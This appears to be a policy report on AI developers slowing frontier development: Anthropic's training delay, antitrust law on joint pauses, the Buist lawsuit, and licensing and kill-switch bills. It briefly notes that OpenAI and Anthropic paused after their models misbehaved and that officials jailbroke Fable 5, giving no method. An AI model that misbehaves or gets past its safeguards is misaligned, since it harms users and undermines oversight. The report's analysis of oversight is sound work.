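On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other measures. Anthropic had held back general releases while it improved the software that detects misuse, and some launches had slipped. More than 100 staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

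Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. He works at the project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. In Gan's model, a developer is nearly indifferent to a very small change from its chosen pace, so a delay this short is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

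The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland's median estimate is that a developer keeping to it throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

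Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer and as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. The formal models would predict roughly this pattern, in which a company accepts much more delay under a common rule than it chooses for itself.

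Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. The companies had finished these models before they heard of Anthropic's delay, so the releases are not evidence of how rivals responded to it. They do show that Anthropic was ahead when it chose to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be, so Anthropic's choice is weak evidence of what a company in third place would do.

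Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's trading can have many causes, particularly less than two weeks after a company's first share sale. But the rise would be surprising if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its place in the race because of a six-week delay. They may have agreed with Lifland that the delay was small, or thought that a reputation for care would attract customers.

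Measuring restraint properly requires knowing what each company had planned before it decided to slow down. Release dates are a poor substitute, since a company may postpone a model because of faults, lack of chips or weak results, and then give safety as the reason. OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, while Altman was discussing a pause. A company in that position gives up less by stopping a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

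Comparing companies that paused with those that did not would not solve the problem either, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their own models had misbehaved and so already differed from their rivals. Anthropic's next decision should be easier to judge. It has named January as the new date for starting training and said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. METR's staff may be able to see from inside the company whether that progress or something else determines when training begins.

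## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The pauses of 2026 raised no obvious antitrust problem, because each company paused independently. But American courts treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the clearest violations of antitrust law. In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies would agree to limit how fast they develop AI, which could count as such an agreement.

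### What counts as an agreement, and how courts judge it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A company acting alone cannot violate it, so a plaintiff must first prove an agreement, though not necessarily a signed one. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose the same conditions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that they had spoken to one another, because they knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

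Similar behaviour alone is not enough to break antitrust law, however. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons for staying out. An AI company that slows down because it expects its rivals to do the same has probably broken no law, as long as nobody promised anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a shared pace because it would lose by speeding up, so that pace could be legal too.

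Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court in most cases judges it by its effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff shows harm to competition, the companies offer a benefit that might outweigh it, and the court asks whether they could have achieved the benefit with a milder restriction. But agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, or in themselves, which means the court will not hear any justification for them.

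The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. These plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a sympathetic administration cannot make a slowdown legally safe just by promising not to sue.

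### Which kinds of safety cooperation are risky

| Form of cooperation | How a US court would probably judge it | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings and reports of incidents | By its effects; usually lawful | Revealing prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common tests and safety standards | By their effects; usually lawful | Shutting out a rival, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
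| Joint delay of a release | Possibly illegal in itself | Withholding a finished product that customers want |
| Joint pause in training | Possibly illegal in itself | Binding promises and penalties for breaking them |

The first two rows cover most of the cooperation that safety researchers ask for. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead says that joint testing, incident reports and even joint development of models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and he suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns something about what the rival will sell and when, and courts worry that such knowledge helps companies avoid competing.

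Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. The Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability. An AI standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would raise the same suspicion.

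A joint delay of release looks most like an ordinary restriction of output, because customers lose something they could have bought. A joint pause in training is further from the market, and judges have little experience of agreements not to do research. The Supreme Court has sometimes avoided the per se rule for unfamiliar arrangements, or where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it accepted that college football teams need common rules and judged their limit on televised games by its effects, but still struck the limit down.

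The antitrust risk also depends on how companies design a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. But if the companies sign a contract with one another, a court might rule it illegal without considering their reasons.

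In a third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one company's model fails. This is easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failure would still hold back its rivals' products, and a court could see the separate contracts as parts of one plan, as one did with the cinema chain's letters. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI report on each company's own practices, and a bad report about one does not oblige the other to stop.

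Felstead points out a conflict between making a pause work and keeping it legal. A pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating. Each would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. The vague public support for "pacing" that Leicht criticised is much safer in court, but it does less to slow anyone down.

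### Public safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce unsafe buildings and bridges. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. The Court did not need to decide whether low bids made bridges less safe, because Congress had chosen competition and a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

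The argument for slowing the commercial race is that competition makes developers take too much risk, as it does in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Even if the economics were sound, a company that presented this to a judge would be making the same argument that the engineers lost with. It would do better to argue that a safety agreement helps competition, perhaps by giving customers enough confidence to buy products whose safety they cannot check. That argument supports an agreement on common tests better than an agreement to pause. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

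A 1969 case against American carmakers helps explain why enforcers distrust rivals who cooperate for the public good. The carmakers had begun sharing their patents on pollution equipment in the 1950s, free of charge, and presented this as a joint effort against smog. The Justice Department sued the four largest of them and their trade association, alleging that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on agreed dates, and that this had delayed cleaner cars. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

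In Gan's model of open publication, sharing slows dangerous research. The Justice Department alleged that the carmakers' sharing agreement had a similar effect, but on pollution controls. AI companies that agreed to share all their safety research might likewise each do less of it, and lose their reason to take part in the competition on safety that Amodei calls a race to the top.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for taking part in a cartel with Daimler. All three could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, and assured one another that none would try to outdo the others. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to a common design for the tank's filler neck or to joint work on software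 for dosing the fluid.

The Commission objected to the carmakers' limit on technical development, and a cap on AI capabilities would also be such a limit, even though AI companies' motives might look better because they would be holding back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one. The case also suggests that a safety standard should leave each company free to do better than the standard requires, and to say so in its advertising.

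### The request for a waiver

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about in a letter asking the agencies for guidance on AI safety. The old guidelines would have offered little reassurance about a slowdown, because their "safety zones" covered companies with at most 20 per cent of a market between them, or research projects with at least three independent competitors. A slowdown that included all the frontier developers would meet neither condition.

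By July 2026 the two agencies were working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics told them that legal uncertainty may be discouraging joint evaluations of AI models. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for clear rules on common standards and safety testing. These requests mostly concerned the safer kinds of cooperation.

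A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would go much further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would protect companies that agree to delay developing or releasing a model because of certain security risks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI companies do not cooperate more. Its writers helped develop an earlier proposal for such a law, and their institute supports the bill.

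The best evidence that antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its executive director told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Other evidence is weaker because it is mostly what companies and their employees say about their lawyers. A company that does not want to cooperate can also blame the law, and Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has not joined the Forum, although the same law applies to the companies that have.

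Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would cover less than his plan requires. Companies can already lawfully discuss most safety findings, and the legal risk begins when they agree to limit what they develop. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination on the pace of development would need government support.

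Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and he is right about admitting evaluators and about pauses by a single company. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's point does not extend to a joint limit on speed. OpenAI and Anthropic could each adopt the same limit independently, but they could not promise each other to keep it without antitrust risk.

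Federal officials have been suspicious of the request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to limit development together. Ferguson does not oppose cooperation in general, since he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown and be much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors, and a pause could do this for the leading companies if it let them keep their customers while spending less on new models.

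Some critics of the AI industry agree with the administration about this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too want the companies to hold safety talks under suitable rules. A narrow, supervised exemption would be useful even to a government that distrusts the companies asking for it, because the government could see the terms of an agreement and stop it if it went too far.

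### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

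The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret meetings. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' public support was the acceptance. They treat his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the executives' fears about safety are fake.

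The companies' main defences are predictable even before they say how they will answer. They can argue that they made no agreement. Amodei asked for permission before any agreement on pace, which suggests he did not think he already had one, and the others endorsed an aim without accepting a particular limit. *Twombly* helps the companies if each had its own reasons for caution. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs, because Amodei openly invited his rivals to act together and they answered within hours. The plaintiffs' most useful fact may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Its value depends on whether that work concerned safety tests or limits on speed.

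The companies can also point out that since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), rivals have been free to petition the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, so the dispute is about whatever the companies agreed to do before the government acted.

The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers were harmed. To win damages, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which is as hard for them as for anyone trying to measure restraint. An injunction would be easier to obtain because they would need to show only a threat of harm, but they would still have to prove the agreement.

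The September reports describe a complaint and a demand for a jury trial. The companies would usually next move to dismiss the case, and a judge would then decide whether public statements are enough to suggest an agreement. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages between the companies, and lawyers elsewhere would probably become more cautious about safety talks. A dismissal for lack of an agreement would leave open whether a real agreement to slow down is legal.

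The White House accord, signed eleven days after the suit, does not settle that either. Its signatories promised, with President Trump's approval, to meet regularly about safety standards. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices and accepted it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. If the AI companies used their standards meetings to agree on release dates, the president's approval would be a weak defence.

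### Forms that protection could take

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether existing law could deal with companies agreeing to slow the release of new capabilities for safety, or whether the companies needed an exemption or guidance. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the answers on 17 November. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber did not name the experts beside their answers or give a count, so the answers are a rough guide to professional opinion.

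One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and feared that accepting safety as an excuse would lead to many other excuses. A third opposed an exemption because they thought the government should instead regulate frontier models before release. The experts who wanted guidance preferred it partly because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a law. But a company planning a two-year slowdown would want to know that the rules will last.

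| Form of protection | Who must act | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Does it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute, such as the Schiff–Banks bill | Congress | Yes | Yes, if the companies meet its conditions |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Yes, as a statement of its intentions | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by giving notice | Not without an amendment | No, but it can limit damages |
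| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and attorney general | Perhaps, for national defence | It gives the companies a defence |
| Government mandate | Usually Congress | Yes | Largely, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to a company that asks whether the department would challenge its plan. Just Security objects that these answers often take months, which is too slow when researchers find an urgent danger. The delay is partly a choice, since the department and the FTC promised during the Covid-19 pandemic to answer requests about public health within seven days. The letter's greater weakness is that it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so the Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if the companies had received one.

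The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and given its present name in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by their effects. It also lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act suits joint safety tests well, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, and most agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would not protect a joint delay or pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that clearly reduce risk, provided the companies agree on them through an open process with a time limit and a review. The Act also works best for formal contracts, whereas researchers who discover a dangerous capability may need to call a rival the same day.

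Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a less familiar route. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, and companies that follow the agreement's terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Of the routes that need no new law, this one seems the most capable of protecting a slowdown from private suits. But governments have mainly used it to increase supply, and an agreement to hold back AI would need an administration willing to call that national defence. An administration that describes the companies' request as an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to do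 so.

The Schiff–Banks bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The antitrust agencies had issued guidance in 2014 to reassure companies, but companies stayed nervous until Congress passed the act 20 months later. The new bill lists the risks that would justify cooperation, including help with biological weapons and a serious loss of human ability to oversee or switch off AI. It also lists AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers, which covers much of what worries Amodei.

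Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop it. The word "only" could make the test hard to satisfy, because a plaintiff could argue that a company short of chips, as OpenAI was in September, had another reason to delay. Strict conditions make the protection harder to abuse but leave honest companies less sure that it covers them.

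Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill. No exemption was in force when the Buist plaintiffs sued. Even the cybersecurity law is temporary, and in November banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend its protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

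Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution. If a law required every developer to stop when its models reached a specified level of danger, the companies would not need to agree on anything. The engineers' case supports this approach, because the Court objected to private groups deciding for themselves that competition was too dangerous, whereas Congress is free to make that decision. But a mandate is harder to pass than an exemption, and the government would have to choose the limit itself.

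### Whom an exemption would bind

An exemption permits an agreement without requiring one, so it could be enough to slow the commercial race if the companies are in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need penalties, and an exemption might help by letting companies write them into an enforceable contract. Under existing antitrust law, such a contract is close to worthless because courts will not order a company to carry out an illegal restraint.

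Any developer that didn't join an agreement to slow down would remain free to race, and SpaceXAI's absence from the Frontier Model Forum suggests that some might not join. An agreement that covered more of the market would do more to slow the race, but it would also face stricter treatment under competition law and so have a greater need for an exemption.

The exemption would do even less to restrain Chinese companies, which could overtake American developers that slowed down for too long. The Schiff–Banks bill would help American developers protect their lead by letting them coordinate against distillation. They could agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, but this would fail if one of them sold a similar model to everyone. Coordination might give the United States more time before China caught up, but it would not give either government a reason to race less.

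An American statute would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The treaty allows an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. An agreement among all frontier developers to slow down might not meet the last condition, even if a regulator accepted that avoiding a catastrophe benefits consumers.

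The Dutch competition authority faced a similar question in 2013, when energy companies planned to close five old coal power stations together as part of a national climate agreement. The authority weighed the cleaner air against the higher price of electricity, which an American court might have refused to do, but found the benefit too small. The Dutch government later brought about the closures by setting efficiency standards for power stations. The benefit of an agreement to slow AI development would be much larger if the danger is real, but much harder to prove.

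China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology, and it can apply to agreements made abroad that affect competition in China. It allows exceptions for common standards, research and certain public interests, but companies generally have to show that consumers benefit and that the agreement does not severely restrict competition. The Chinese government could probably find a way to approve a pause it wanted, and its approval might also help Chinese companies in American courts. When US buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's legal system. A slowdown that included both American and Chinese developers would therefore be legally safest if each government ordered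 its own companies to take part, which would make it more like a treaty than a private agreement.

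## Licensing and speed limits in national law

A government can avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer in its territory to slow down, but it has to decide what to order. Governments have adopted or proposed rules that range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to limiting how fast models may improve. The rules differ mainly in when officials can hold a developer back.

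| Type of rule | What the developer must do | When officials can hold it back | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Never, though they can fine it for breaking the rules | California's SB 53 |
| Mandatory testing | Test for dangers and reduce them | After a test goes badly, if the law gives them that power | EU AI Act |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission to offer a model | Before customers can use the model | China's registration rules; MONITOR Act |
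| Approval before training | Wait for permission to start a training run | Before the model exists | None in force in the US, EU or China |
| Limit on growth | Keep improvement below a set rate | Throughout development | SAFE AI Act draft |

A developer can use a model long before selling it, so under a rule that covers only release, a company may still use its new model to develop the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement happens. A uniform review also does little to reduce the gain from speed. If officials hold every model for 60 days, all developers reach the market 60 days later in the same order, so finishing a month ahead of a rival is worth about as much as before. The incentive changes if careless developers have to wait longer than careful ones. A company that has reached a limit on growth gains nothing by working faster.

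*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation from September that would go further than any of these rules by banning superintelligence permanently. It would also create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A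 large developer has to follow its own plan, but the state does not decide how strict the plan is.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought the disclosure these laws required would produce the evidence for a better law later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on this modest approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks.

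California may soon go further. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. They think the states may act faster than Congress. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

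The EU AI Act already requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", but they don't need the European Commission's permission to release them. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also reduce the dangers the model poses, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

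China's rules come closer to a licence. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators must approve such a service before it launches. Their tests focus on forbidden political content, discrimination and other harmful output, so passing them shows little about whether people could lose control of a model. The measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, and they don't limit how fast it trains new ones.

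China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the Chinese outlet ifeng (2026). These standards could cover training, but the announcement was not a draft law.

### How Washington shut off Anthropic's newest models

The United States had no federal licence for AI models in June 2026. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order that asked leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Ten days later, his administration used export law to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market.

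On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

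Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Lawfare called the practical effect a "global kill switch". Anthropic's other models stayed available. Late the same day, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. A US official confirmed the order to the press, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

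The government's reasons came out gradually. Anthropic said the directive arrived on Friday afternoon and did not specify the national security concern. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials had discovered a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, only days after its release. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* cites an administration official who said another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos, so both reports could describe the same weakness.

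Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt essentially all new releases. This is plausible, because researchers have found ways round the safeguards of most leading models. But Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, according to a statement in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

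The order also stretched export law. A foreign customer who sends a question to Fable receives an answer but never possesses the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the department used laws on transfers of sensitive technology to control mere use. According to Lawfare, the order nevertheless had a plausible legal basis, probably in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

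The government relaxed the restriction in stages. By 30 June, it had authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. According to Nolan, the suspension lasted several weeks. By November, Anthropic was selling the newer Fable 5.2 to the public.

The case shows that a state can, within hours, stop one of its own companies from selling a model, even without a law for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that a state can stop development. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the models, which probably slowed some work, but the order did not forbid training. The order also applied to only one company, so rivals could keep selling, and its main commercial effect may have been to send them customers. Just Security warned that without broader safety regulation, the department might have to send further private, one-off orders, leaving the industry and the public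 unsure what the danger was.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had begun work on a general rule before the shutdown. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The block would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

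On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a legal duty of care on developers, but would override state AI laws.

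By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

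| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Trahan; Obernolte not formally on board | Schiff | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Main approach | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards for models in internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
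| Limit on growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator chooses to set one |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing scheme of the three. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The administration has held up GPT-5.6 and, through its SI Force, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

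The SAFE AI draft reaches further into a company because it would require testing before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI's power to require human oversight would let it ban fully automated AI research.

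The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how such a system might sort developers by size. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. According to PolicyRisk, its thresholds were $50 million for developers and $5 billion in revenue for very large firms. Developers would report on each new frontier model, and the largest would also need checks by government-licensed private organisations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general who opted in could enforce alongside the US Attorney General. Defying an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges.

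These fines are small beside the revenue at stake. Anthropic's quarterly sales average about $125 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take less than 1 per cent. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes the separate AI Kill Switch Act, which would fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, still only 16 per cent of Anthropic's daily sales. A company that expected speed to win it the market might treat any of these fines as a business expense, which would be harder to do with a blocked release or a criminal charge.

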